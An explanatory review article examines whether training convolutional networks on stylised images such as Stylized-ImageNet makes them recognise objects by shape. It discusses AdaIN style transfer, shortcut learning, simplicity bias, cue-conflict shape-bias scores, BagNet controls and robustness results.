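# Does training on stylised images make a neural network learn shape?

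## The argument for training on stylised images

Training on stylised images is a method for changing which properties of a picture a neural network uses to recognise objects. Before training, a program repaints each photograph in the colours and surface patterns of another image, usually a painting, while keeping the layout of the scene. A repainted cat may have watercolour blotches instead of fur, but it still has the outline of a cat. The hope is that a network trained on such pictures will recognise objects by shape, and that shape will be more reliable than surface patterns such as fur or brickwork when conditions change. In the best-known case, described in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made one repainted copy of each photograph in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes of object, using the style of a randomly chosen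 painting. They named the new collection Stylized-ImageNet.

### Classifiers, cues and shortcuts

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process the picture in a series of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the previous layer, and each filter gives a high number wherever a certain pattern appears. Filters in the early layers detect edges at particular angles, while those in later layers detect larger and more complicated patterns. The grid of numbers from one filter is called a feature map, or channel. Training sets the filters by comparing the network's answers with the correct labels and adjusting the filters a little at a time to reduce the errors.

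Researchers randomly split their labelled pictures into training data, which the network learns from, and test data, which they hold back to see how it does on new pictures. A good test score doesn't show which cue the network uses, where a cue is any property of the image that helps predict the class. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore solve the task using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. It did well on test pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when position no longer predicted the class.

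Position was a shortcut here, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. This differs from memorising, in which a network fits the labels of individual training images using details that do not carry over to new images. Ordinary test data expose memorising, because they lack the memorised details, but they do not expose a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut, though existing definitions agree that a shortcut is easy to learn.

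Texture is a surface pattern whose statistics are the same across a region, such as fur or brickwork. It depends on scale, and Geirhos and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a picture full of bottles is a texture even though a single bottle has a shape. Local shape means the contours of an object's parts, such as an ear or a wheel, and global shape is the outline or arrangement of the whole object. Images can also be described by spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across the picture. Low-frequency content changes slowly, like a sky fading towards the horizon. High-frequency content changes over a few pixels and includes fine detail, sharp edges and noise. These frequency ranges don't correspond neatly to shape and texture, because a crisp outline is both a shape cue and high-frequency content.

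Stylisation is a form of data augmentation, which makes new training examples by changing old ones in ways that keep the label correct. The usual example is mirroring a photograph of a cat. In *Style Augmentation*, Jackson, Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues (2018) observed that mirroring and cropping teach a network nothing about variations in colour and texture, so they proposed also changing the style of training images at random.

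### How the repainting works

Stylized-ImageNet relies on a technique from Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. Adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN, starts with a content image (the photograph) and a style image (the painting). An encoder, which consists of the first layers of an already trained classifier, turns each of them into a stack of feature maps. For every channel the program computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over all positions in the image. It then subtracts the photograph's mean, divides by the photograph's standard deviation, multiplies by the painting's standard deviation and adds the painting's mean:

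$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\left(\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right)+\mu(y)$$

Here x stands for the photograph's feature maps and y for the painting's. Suppose one channel of the photograph holds the values 2, 2, 6, 6. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 2, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1, −1, 1, 1. If the same channel of the painting has mean 10 and standard deviation 3, multiplying by 3 and adding 10 gives 7, 7, 13, 13. The values now have the painting's average and spread, but the high and low values are in the same places as before. Huang and Belongie give the example of a channel that detects a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes raises the channel's average, while the photograph still determines where the channel is stronger or weaker. Finally, a second network, the decoder, turns the altered feature maps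 back into a picture. A setting α between 0 and 1 blends the altered maps with the original ones. Stylized-ImageNet uses α = 1, the full effect.

The formula changes only two numbers per channel, which does not guarantee that the old texture disappears. That also depends on the decoder that produces the image. Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf (2020), in *Permuted AdaIN*, swapped these statistics between images inside an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds its input) and found that colour and overall appearance moved across while the fine details of the original stayed. An older, slower method of style transfer replaced the fine details too. Nuriel and colleagues' autoencoder had learned only to rebuild photographs, whereas Huang and Belongie trained their decoder to match the style of paintings, so Stylized-ImageNet probably loses more of the original detail.

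### The argument in five steps

The idea is older than Stylized-ImageNet. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation* (2017) describes the training of an object detector on computer-generated scenes in which every object had a random colour, gradient or checker pattern, so that only size and shape could identify the object. Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, put random photographs on the surfaces of 3D car models and wrote that such variation would "force" the network to learn the essential features of the object. With artistic styles in place of checker patterns, the argument runs as follows:

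1. In photographs, texture predicts the class.
2. Random styles break the link between texture and class.
3. Shape survives the repainting.
4. Varied appearance makes it costly to memorise individual images.
5. So a network that does well on the stylised training images has learned shape.

A further claim is that using shape has a practical benefit. Rain, snow and camera noise easily distort texture, while an object's shape stays fairly stable. A network that uses shape should therefore have better corruption robustness, which is accuracy on images with noise, blur, weather effects or compression that were absent from its training images.

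In support of the first premise, Geirhos and colleagues asked in 2018: "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" The second premise is the best supported. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) states formally that if an image depends on a relevant property and an irrelevant one, and the label is independent of the irrelevant property, then minimising the average error favours predictions that ignore the irrelevant property. Picking paintings at random guarantees this independence, at least for whatever the painting replaces.

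*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) gives a causal version of the argument. The country where a photograph was taken affects both which animal appears in it and what the landscape looks like, so the landscape predicts the animal. An actual intervention would break this link, for example by moving a cow to the desert. Randomly changing the landscape's appearance imitates that intervention, provided the changes alter everything that depends on the setting and nothing that depends on the class (here, the animal).

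Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) support the fourth premise in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*. They imagine a network that learns "grass" as the sign of a cow and then memorises the few cows that stand in a desert. In their mathematical model, each image has one patch with a genuine feature and another with strong random noise. They prove that a two-layer network learns only the common genuine features and fits the remaining images through their noise. When augmentation makes all the genuine features equally common, the network learns every one of them. The proof assumes a special activation function and patches with far more dimensions than the square of the number of training images. More importantly, random repainting does not balance genuine features like this. One of their experiments is closer to repainting. They moved a planted, misleading feature by up to two pixels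 on each pass through the data, which made the feature harder to learn and so raised test accuracy.

That result is also a reason to consider how often the appearance changes. Jackson and colleagues draw a new random style during training. Stylized-ImageNet has only one painted version of each photograph, so the network sees the same brushstrokes on every pass and could use them to identify the image.

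The weak step is the one from the premises to the conclusion. Premises 1 to 4 establish that the texture cue is gone, that the shape cue remains and that memorising is hard. The conclusion that the network has learned shape also requires that nothing else in the stylised images predicts the class. Evidence that random textures help does not establish this. When Tremblay and colleagues left the random textures off their cars, average precision (a score for finding objects without false alarms) on real street photographs fell from 73.7 to 69.0. When they kept the textures but fixed the lighting, it fell to 67.6. Random appearance was useful, but the scores don't show which cues the detector used.

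### Three meanings of "forces"

Authors in this field often write that stylised images force a network to learn shape. The verb covers three claims of very different strength.

The mildest claim is that a network cannot lower its training error by using the original texture. This is true of the data because the paintings are chosen at random, but the network can still detect texture. Nuriel and colleagues tested a network that had been trained on photographs and stylised copies together, then fine-tuned (trained further) on photographs alone. They froze it and fitted a simple classifier to its last layer to recognise 64 kinds of surface. The classifier was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 89.2% for an ordinary network. The finished network therefore held nearly as much texture information as an ordinary one, though the fine-tuning may have restored some of it.

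A stronger claim is that the network prefers shape, meaning that shape decides its answer when the cues disagree. Researchers test this with cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one class and the texture of another, say a cat with elephant skin. The usual score is the shape bias, for which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the formula

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

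where N counts the answers that match each cue. If a network sees 200 such images and answers with the shape 60 times, with the texture 90 times and with some other class 50 times, its shape bias is 60/150, or 40%. The 50 other answers drop out. The score also concerns disagreements only, and *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) separates it from the question of how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue.

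Nothing in the argument supports the strongest claim, that memorising becomes impossible. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, recall that large networks can fit even random labels, which they can do only by memorising because no cue predicts the class. This is why the word used in premise 4 is "costly" rather than "impossible".

### A toy example with weighted cues

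A little arithmetic shows how the argument can succeed and how it can fail. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and each cue votes for one of them. The cues err independently: whether texture is right about an image has no bearing on whether shape is. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate a result from 1982: the rule with the fewest errors adds up the votes and gives each voter the weight

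$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the probability that the voter is right. This is the log-odds of being right. Let shape be right 90% of the time and texture 95%. Their weights are ln 9 = 2.20 and ln 19 = 2.94, so texture wins whenever the two disagree. A classifier that follows this rule would call the cat with elephant skin an elephant, and on the training data it would be correct to do so.

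Now repaint a fraction f of the images. On those images texture is right half the time, by luck, so overall it is right

$$0.95(1-f) + 0.5f = 0.95 - 0.45f$$

of the time. This falls below 0.90 when f exceeds 0.05/0.45 = 1/9, about 11%.

| Share of images repainted | Texture is right | Texture's weight | Shape's weight | Winner of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2.94 | 2.20 | texture |
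| 1/9 | 90% | 2.20 | 2.20 | tie |
| 1/2 | 72.5% | 0.97 | 2.20 | shape |
| all | 50% | 0 | 2.20 | shape |

The argument works with two cues. But a third cue that survives the repainting and is right 92% of the time would have a weight of ln 11.5 = 2.44, which is greater than the weight of shape at every value of f. The position of the stars and moons could be such a cue, because repainting doesn't move them.

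The outcome is worst when every image is stylised. Texture then has no weight, which leaves only shape and the third cue. Because the third cue has more weight, it decides the answer whenever the two disagree. The best rule therefore gives the third cue's answer on every image, and shape never changes the outcome. The classifier does not use shape even though texture predicted the class before stylisation, random styles broke that link, shape survived, and the classifier memorised nothing.

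### Easy cues and simplicity bias

Real networks depart from this rule in several ways. For example, the toy gives each cue one fixed weight, but a network can use a cue on some images and ignore it on others. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports networks that relied on simple cues only for the groups of images where those cues worked. A network trained on both photographs and paintings might do the same, using texture for the photographs and something else for the paintings, in which case the 11% threshold would mean little.

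The toy accounts only for how reliable a cue is, and its largest omission is how easy the cue is to learn. Networks also favour easy cues, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues built data in which a single cut on one cue classified 95% of examples correctly. The other cues were always right, but each needed six cuts because the two classes alternated in seven bands. The networks used only the easy cue and scored about 95%. Scrambling all the other cues did not change their answers. When the researchers removed the easy cue, the same networks learned the harder ones and reached 100%.

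That last result supports stylisation, since removing an easy cue did make the networks use the harder ones. But another of their data sets had one cue with five bands and many with seven, all perfectly reliable, and the networks used only the five-band cue. When a cue is removed, networks apparently turn to the easiest one still available. Whether that is shape depends on which other cues remain after stylisation.

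In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call the two influences predictivity, which is how reliably a cue indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They compared trained networks with the statistically best classifier. When one cue was right 90% of the time and the other was right 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times larger, the networks relied on the larger signal more than the best classifier would. The effect grew with depth, and linear models showed little of it. In a version with pictures, a standard image network favoured the colour of a large circle over the more reliable colour of a small square. Hermann and colleagues suggest that texture and background are so available because they cover so much of the image. If so, a network may keep relying on texture well past the point at which it would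 stop in the toy example.

"Easy" has no settled definition. Shah and colleagues measure it by counting cuts, which works for their artificial data but does not transfer to cues such as fur and ears. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists rival accounts in which a simple cue is one of low frequency, one that a linear readout can recover from an untrained network, or one that depends on a low-dimensional projection of the input. The amount of data also matters. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) describe learning as a trade-off between the complexity of a rule and the errors it leaves. On their account, a network moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex cue only once there is enough data for the gain in accuracy to outweigh the added complexity. So nobody can tell just from a stylised data set which cue will be easiest for a network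 to learn.

### The dilemma

One risk of repainting training images is that a shortcut survives and the network still uses it, which simplicity bias makes likely if the shortcut is easy to learn. Position and size could survive, as could the sharp edges and fine detail that AdaIN may leave in place. Another candidate is a frequency shortcut, a small set of spatial frequencies that is enough for a network to assign a particular class. Local shape could also be a shortcut, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reports that ordinary networks already depend heavily on it. A network that recognised stylised cats by their ears alone would be using shape, but not the global shape that defenders of the argument have in mind.

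A more thorough repainting might remove these cues too, but some of them are useful on ordinary photographs, so losing them lowers accuracy there. Losing texture also lowers accuracy. In the two-cue example, the best rule is right on 95% of photographs, while a classifier that has learned to disregard texture is right on 90%. Texture is sometimes a real property of the class, as skin texture is for elephants, and Ilse and colleagues' causal diagram includes it with shape among the features that the class itself produces. Mixing photographs back into the training data should reduce the loss of accuracy, but it also makes texture a somewhat useful cue again.

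Ilse and colleagues concede that in practice one usually cannot check whether an augmentation changes all the features it should, or damages features that belong to the class. They still expect it to help when weakening the misleading link recovers more useful signal than the damage destroys.

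## Stylized-ImageNet, the founding experiment

A premise of the argument for stylisation is that ordinary networks rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in 2018 by showing cue-conflict images to people and networks. They then trained a network on stylised photographs and tested it on the same cue-conflict images.

### Making the cue-conflict images

The shapes came from 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and bicycle. The textures came from 48 other pictures, three per category. These showed fur or skin for animals and, for most man-made objects, many examples of the object crowded together, such as bottles side by side. The researchers replaced any source picture that one of their four test networks failed to recognise. Otherwise a network might have ignored a texture only because it could not recognise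 that texture.

To combine a shape with a texture, they used a slower style transfer method than AdaIN. A program gradually adjusts the pixels of an image until, in an already trained network, the image's feature maps resemble those of the object photograph and the correlations between its channels resemble those of the texture picture. These correlations reflect which patterns tend to appear together but not where, so they capture the texture without the layout.

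The sources allow 160 × 48 = 7,680 combinations, too many for one person to view in a session. The researchers made 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of them, both cues came from the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. The researchers left these out of the analysis, which gave 1,200 images with conflicting cues.

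Silhouettes and line drawings would have isolated shape more cleanly, but ordinary networks do badly on them because they look so unlike photographs. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* describes style transfer as a practical alternative because it keeps more of the statistics of natural images.

### How people and networks answered

Each trial lasted 2.2 seconds. A participant looked at a small square for 0.3 seconds, saw the image for 0.2 seconds and then saw random visual noise for another 0.2 seconds, which limits further processing of the image. That left 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told participants to click on the category they believed they had seen, and did not mention shape or texture. Participants had practised on 320 ordinary photographs, with a beep after each wrong answer.

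The full study involved 97 people and 48,560 trials across nine experiments, several of which used silhouettes, line drawings or plain textures. Only ten people saw the cue-conflict images under neutral instructions. Each viewed all 1,280 images, which took 47 minutes.

These participants had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks had 1,000 classes to choose from, so the researchers converted their answers to the 16 categories, counting "tabby cat" as "cat", for example. ResNet-50, a standard CNN with 50 layers, had a shape bias of 22.1% after ordinary training on ImageNet. Three other networks scored 17.2% (VGG-16), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet). Ten people is a small sample, but the gap between people and networks is much too wide to come from chance differences between participants.

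Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. The group told to click on the shape answered almost exactly as the neutral group had. The group told to ignore the shape and click on the texture still often chose the shape, so the human result does not depend on how people understood the task. It may depend partly on the set-up. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* criticises the response icons for showing the outlines of objects, and the images for having texture fill the background as well as the object.

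Geirhos and colleagues also made conflict images without style transfer, by cutting silhouettes out of texture pictures. People again favoured shape, but the networks favoured texture less strongly than they had with the style-transfer images. The size of a network's texture bias therefore depends on the method used to make the images.

### The repainted training set

For the training images, the researchers used 79,434 paintings from Painter by Numbers, a collection on the data-science site Kaggle. They repainted each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs once, which meant using each painting about 16 times.

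AdaIN was fast enough for a data set of this size. Using it also meant that the training images and the cue-conflict images came from different programs, so a network could not do well on the test merely by learning to undo one program's effects. The separation is only partial, since both programs perform style transfer. But the cut-out silhouettes involve no style transfer, and on these the network trained on stylised images still chose the shape more often than the ordinary network did.

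The styles don't have to come from paintings. Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?*, trained networks on photographs together with stylised copies, taking the styles from either paintings or other photographs. On a large set of pictures of materials such as wood and glass, photographs worked about as well as paintings. Two of the three style-transfer methods became less effective when each style photograph had to come from the same class as the picture it restyled. Lin and colleagues conclude that the styles need to be diverse. Another possible explanation is that wood restyled with other wood keeps some of its link between texture and class.

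Stylisation also damages shape to some extent. In *Stylized ImageNet*, the page that accompanies their code, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues say that global shapes stay "(more or less) intact". They also write that the data set can "nudge" networks towards shape, a milder verb than "forces", which they use in their paper.

### Results of training on stylised images

ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22% after ordinary training and 81% after training on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN). The architecture was the same in both cases, so the low figure was not a fixed property of the network's design. Training on SIN also increased the shape bias of AlexNet and VGG-16.

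The researchers then tested each network on the other kind of image. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among a network's five best guesses. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 92.9% on photographs but only 16.4% on stylised images. The SIN-trained network scored 79.0% on stylised images, the kind it was trained on, and did better on photographs, at 82.6%.

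This asymmetry is expected if the argument is right. Stylisation destroys much of what the ordinary network relies on, whereas whatever the SIN-trained network learned to use is also present in photographs. But the asymmetry doesn't show which cue the SIN-trained network learned, since object position, for example, would transfer to photographs in the same way.

### The BagNet control

Likewise, the fall to 16.4% shows only that stylisation changes texture enough to mislead an ordinary network. A network trained on stylised images might still learn to use faint traces of the original texture, such as fur.

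To check this, Geirhos and colleagues used a restricted network called a BagNet. Brendel and Bethge built it in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) by replacing many of the 3×3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1×1 filters, which prevents information from spreading far across the image. The network calculates the evidence for each class separately in every small patch, then averages it over the whole image. It ignores how the patches are arranged, so five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle would.

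BagNets do well on photographs because small details are often enough to identify the object. Brendel and Bethge found that their BagNets recognised book jackets mainly by the lettering and flamingos by their beaks. The networks often recognised the tench, a fish that anglers like to be photographed holding, by fingers against a greenish background.

Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets with three patch sizes on stylised images and compared them with BagNets trained on photographs. The table gives each network's top-5 accuracy on new images of the kind it trained on.

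| Network | Largest area it can combine | Photographs | Stylised images | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 92.9% | 79.0% | 13.9 |
| BagNet-33 | 33×33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% | 37.5 |
| BagNet-17 | 17×17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% | 51.0 |
| BagNet-9 | 9×9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% | 60.0 |

A 9-pixel patch spans 4% of the width of a 224-pixel image. A network limited to patches of this size reached 70.0% accuracy on photographs but only 10.0% on stylised images. Random guessing would give 0.5%, so stylising removed most of the very local information but not all of it.

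The BagNet results are the study's best evidence that local texture was gone, because they concern the data rather than one network's preference. A network with a high shape bias might be ignoring textures that are still informative. The BagNets could use only small patches and were trained on the stylised images, so any reliable local pattern would have helped them, but they learned little from patches 9 pixels wide.

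Patches of 33 pixels provided much more information. BagNet-33 put the right class among its top five for nearly half of the stylised images. A patch of that size can hold an eye or a beak, so some of the remaining information is probably local shape. ResNet-50 scored 30 points higher than BagNet-33, so information from larger areas also helps. Global shape is an obvious candidate, but the background layout and the object's size also extend beyond a 33-pixel patch.

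### The starting weights

Before training their networks on stylised images, Geirhos and colleagues initialised them with weights already trained on ImageNet photographs, because this gave better results than random starting weights. Some of the SIN-trained ResNet-50's 82.6% accuracy on photographs could therefore be left over from that earlier training.

The BagNet results suggest that such leftovers don't always survive. BagNet-9 started with weights that gave 70.0% on photographs, but after training on stylised images it scored 10.9% on them. The learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments during training, also started ten times higher than in the later fine-tuning, and large adjustments tend to overwrite earlier learning. A full ResNet-50 may still keep more than a BagNet, since more of what it learned from photographs remains useful on stylised images. The published scores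 don't show what a network would learn from stylised images without first training on photographs.

### Costs and gains

The researchers trained ResNet-50 in four ways and compared the resulting networks on three measures. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first guess is correct. Mean average precision measures object detection. To test this, the researchers used each network as the first stage of a system that draws boxes around objects, and trained that system on Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs. Corruption error averages the network's mistakes on 15 kinds of degraded image, scaled so that the older network AlexNet scores 100.

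| Training images | Top-1 accuracy on photographs | Object detection | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised images | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then fine-tuning on photographs | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

A network trained only on stylised images is 16 percentage points less accurate on photographs than one trained on photographs. Some loss is expected because texture helps classify photographs. Training on both kinds of image recovers nearly all of the loss, and fine-tuning on photographs recovers the rest.

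No single network does best on every measure. Joint training gives the lowest corruption error, 7.4 points below the ordinary network's, but it also lowers accuracy on clean photographs by 1.5 points. Fine-tuning then gives the best accuracy and detection score, but it raises the corruption error by 4.5 points.

The detection scores are also weaker evidence that shape helps than they first appear. Geirhos and colleagues reason that shape should help with detection because the box around an object follows its outline. But the network trained only on stylised images, which had the 81% shape bias, scored 70.6, almost the same as the ordinary network. The score rose to 75.1 only when the training included photographs.

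Corruption error shows a similar pattern. The network trained on stylised images alone scored 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network. That average combines very different results. Compared with the ordinary network, the error fell from 79.8 to 71.2 on Gaussian noise but rose from 76.8 to 89.3 on JPEG compression. The average also understates how well the network copes with corruption, because it includes mistakes the network would have made on the clean images, and on clean photographs it is 16 points behind the ordinary network. Joint training removed most of that gap and lowered the error on 13 of the 15 corruptions. The error rose slightly on the other two, zoom blur and brightness.

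### The blur exception

In a separate test, the researchers compared the SIN-trained network with people on photographs from the 16 categories, using distortions such as noise and low contrast at increasing strengths. The network had not trained on any of these distortions, but it often matched or surpassed people. It also did better than the ordinary ResNet-50 on every distortion except low-pass filtering, which blurs the image by removing high-frequency content.

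Geirhos and colleagues suggest two related reasons: the paintings may give the data set too much high-frequency content, and the network may have come to rely on sharp edges. If they are right, the network could be using shape and still do badly on blurred images, because blur weakens those edges, whereas people can often recognise a blurred object from its overall form. Whether a network that uses shape can cope with degraded images would then depend on which aspect of shape it had learned.

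The broader corruption test partly supports this account. Training on stylised images alone raised the error on defocus blur from 74.7 to 88.8 and on zoom blur from 79.9 to 90.9, though it slightly lowered the error on glass blur. After joint training, the error on defocus blur was 69.6, lower than the ordinary network's 74.7. The weakness thus largely disappears when the network also trains on ordinary photographs, perhaps because many of them contain soft or out-of-focus areas.

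The extra detail may come from the restyling program rather than the paintings. In the supplement to their paper, Lin and colleagues measured the frequency content of photographs, paintings and photographs restyled by the program SACL, which imitates one artist at a time. The restyled photographs had more high-frequency content than either the ordinary photographs or the paintings, so the program must have added some of it. SACL works differently from AdaIN, so the finding may not carry over to SIN.

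In the same supplement, the researchers also filtered the SACL images to remove high frequencies too fine for people to notice. On the pictures of materials, training with photographs alone gave 43.7% accuracy under noise. Adding unfiltered SACL images raised this to 61.9%, but adding filtered ones raised it to only 45.8%. Accuracy under blur hardly changed. Most of the protection against noise therefore came from invisible fine detail, which is not shape in any ordinary sense. On a smaller set of object pictures, filtering removed only about a third of the gain.

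A different measurement makes it harder to accept that the network relies on sharp edges. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) calculated how much a small change to each pixel would alter a network's error, then split this sensitivity into spatial frequencies. ResNet-50 became more sensitive to lower frequencies after training on SIN, which they take as a sign of its greater shape bias. That would seem to make the network more tolerant of blur, not less. But the results are compatible, because sensitivity to a tiny change at one frequency doesn't show how much the network depends on everything at that frequency. A network could respond most strongly to small changes in coarse structure and still fail when all the sharp edges disappear. The cause of the blur exception therefore remains uncertain.

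### The causal claim in the title

The full title of the 2018 paper includes the claim that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness", which is stronger than the experiment can support. Changing the training images raised the network's shape bias, but it also exposed the network to a much wider range of colours and surface patterns and altered the fine detail of every picture. Any of these changes might have caused the lower corruption error. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) proposes that stylisation works as data augmentation and that the shape bias is mostly a by-product.

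The scores fit poorly with the title's claim that increasing shape bias improves accuracy. The network with a shape bias of 81% had the lowest accuracy of the four on photographs. The most accurate network was fine-tuned on ordinary photographs at the end of its training, which later researchers found removes most of the shape bias.

The gain in accuracy may also have a simpler explanation, namely extra training. The best network scored 76.72%, 0.59 points above the ordinary network's 76.13%. It started from weights like the ordinary network's, then had 45 rounds of joint training and 60 more on photographs alone. This gave it 105 extra passes over the photographs and 45 over the stylised copies. Geirhos and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network that had no additional training. A fair test would give a second network the same number of extra passes over photographs alone. The improvement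 in corruption error is much larger and harder to attribute to extra training, but the same control would be useful there too.

Geirhos and colleagues describe the result of stylised training as a "shape-based representation", but the shape bias measures only a network's final answers, so it doesn't show how deeply the training changed the network. In *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) compared the internal representations of AlexNet and ResNet-50 after training on either ImageNet or SIN. They searched for the pair of tiny image changes that best separated the networks by their relative sensitivity to each. If stylised training had reorganised the networks' sensitivities, the best pair should have separated the SIN-trained networks from the ordinary ones.

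Instead, the search separated the networks by architecture. Both versions of AlexNet were more sensitive to changes in detailed, high-contrast areas, while both versions of ResNet-50 were more sensitive to changes in smooth areas. When Feather and colleagues ran the same search on networks with adversarial training, which uses images deliberately altered to fool the network, it did separate them by training method. Because the search looks for the largest difference in a group, it could miss a smaller one, such as the shift towards lower frequencies that Krishnamachari and colleagues measured. It also covers only very small changes to an image. Even so, a network's shape bias can rise from 22% to 81% while its sensitivity to such changes still depends mainly on its architecture.

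## What the shape-bias score measures

The main evidence that stylised images teach a network to use shape is the rise in its shape bias, from 22% to 81% in ResNet-50. However, the score depends on the ratio of shape answers to texture answers on one set of unusual pictures, so it can rise without the network getting better at recognising shapes. A network can also score highly using local shape alone. Several research groups have since built tests that measure the use of shape more directly.

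### What the ratio leaves out

Because the shape bias is a ratio, it doesn't show how often the network recognises either cue. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues compare a network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture right on 2% with one that gets them right on 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the second recognises shapes ten times as often.

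The same thing happens with real data. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) describes cue-conflict images made from 3D computer models. When the images showed only an object's outer contour, five leading networks named the shape correctly in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, which is a shape bias of 56%. People named the shape correctly in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%, which works out at 61%. The two ratios are close, yet people recognised the shape two and a half times as often. (The researchers told people which cue to name, so the 61% is not a preference in the usual sense.)

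Stylised training can raise a network's shape-bias score just by making the network worse at texture. Suppose a network answers with the shape on 20% of cue-conflict images and with the texture on 70%. Its shape bias is 20/90, or 22%. If training cuts the texture answers to 5% and leaves the shape answers at 20%, the shape bias becomes 20/25, or 80%. Geirhos and colleagues reported a rise of almost exactly this size. Their network did learn something, since it became far better at recognising stylised images, but the shape bias doesn't measure how much of the change came from better use of shape and how much from the loss of texture.

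Random guessing also raises a low score. A program that picks one of the 16 categories at random matches the shape and the texture equally often, so its shape bias is 50%, more than twice that of an ordinary ResNet-50. Damaging a network that favours texture could therefore make it appear to rely more on shape. Kim and colleagues saw a rise of this kind when they gradually reduced the precision of the numbers stored in several ResNets from 32 bits to 2. Accuracy on photographs fell while the shape preference on cue-conflict images rose.

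Reducing the networks' 1,000 classes to the test's 16 categories also distorts the score. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third, but the test allows only cats and dogs, its answer is counted as "cat". Kim and colleagues found that, with all their classes available, ordinary CNNs named the shape on an average of 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture on 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Those averages correspond to shape biases of 16% and 40% for the same networks and images.

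### Removing one cue at a time

A network may also prefer a cue in cue-conflict images without relying on it in ordinary photographs. For example, it may choose the texture's category just because the image contains so much texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided cue conflicts. They weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and measured how much accuracy remained.

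To suppress shape, the researchers used patch shuffling, which cuts an image into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. With three squares per side, each about 75 pixels wide, many parts of an object stay whole but lose their arrangement. They count this as suppressing global shape. They test local shape with six squares per side, each about 37 pixels wide, so that the cuts also run through parts such as heads and wheels. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square unchanged.

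They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it, giving more weight to those of a similar colour. This smooths fur or grass but keeps strong outlines. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

Twenty people did the same task. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for 0.2 seconds, and chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of the 2018 icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. CLIP is a network trained to match images with their captions. The version here is a vision transformer, a design that divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other.

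| | Texture weakened | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

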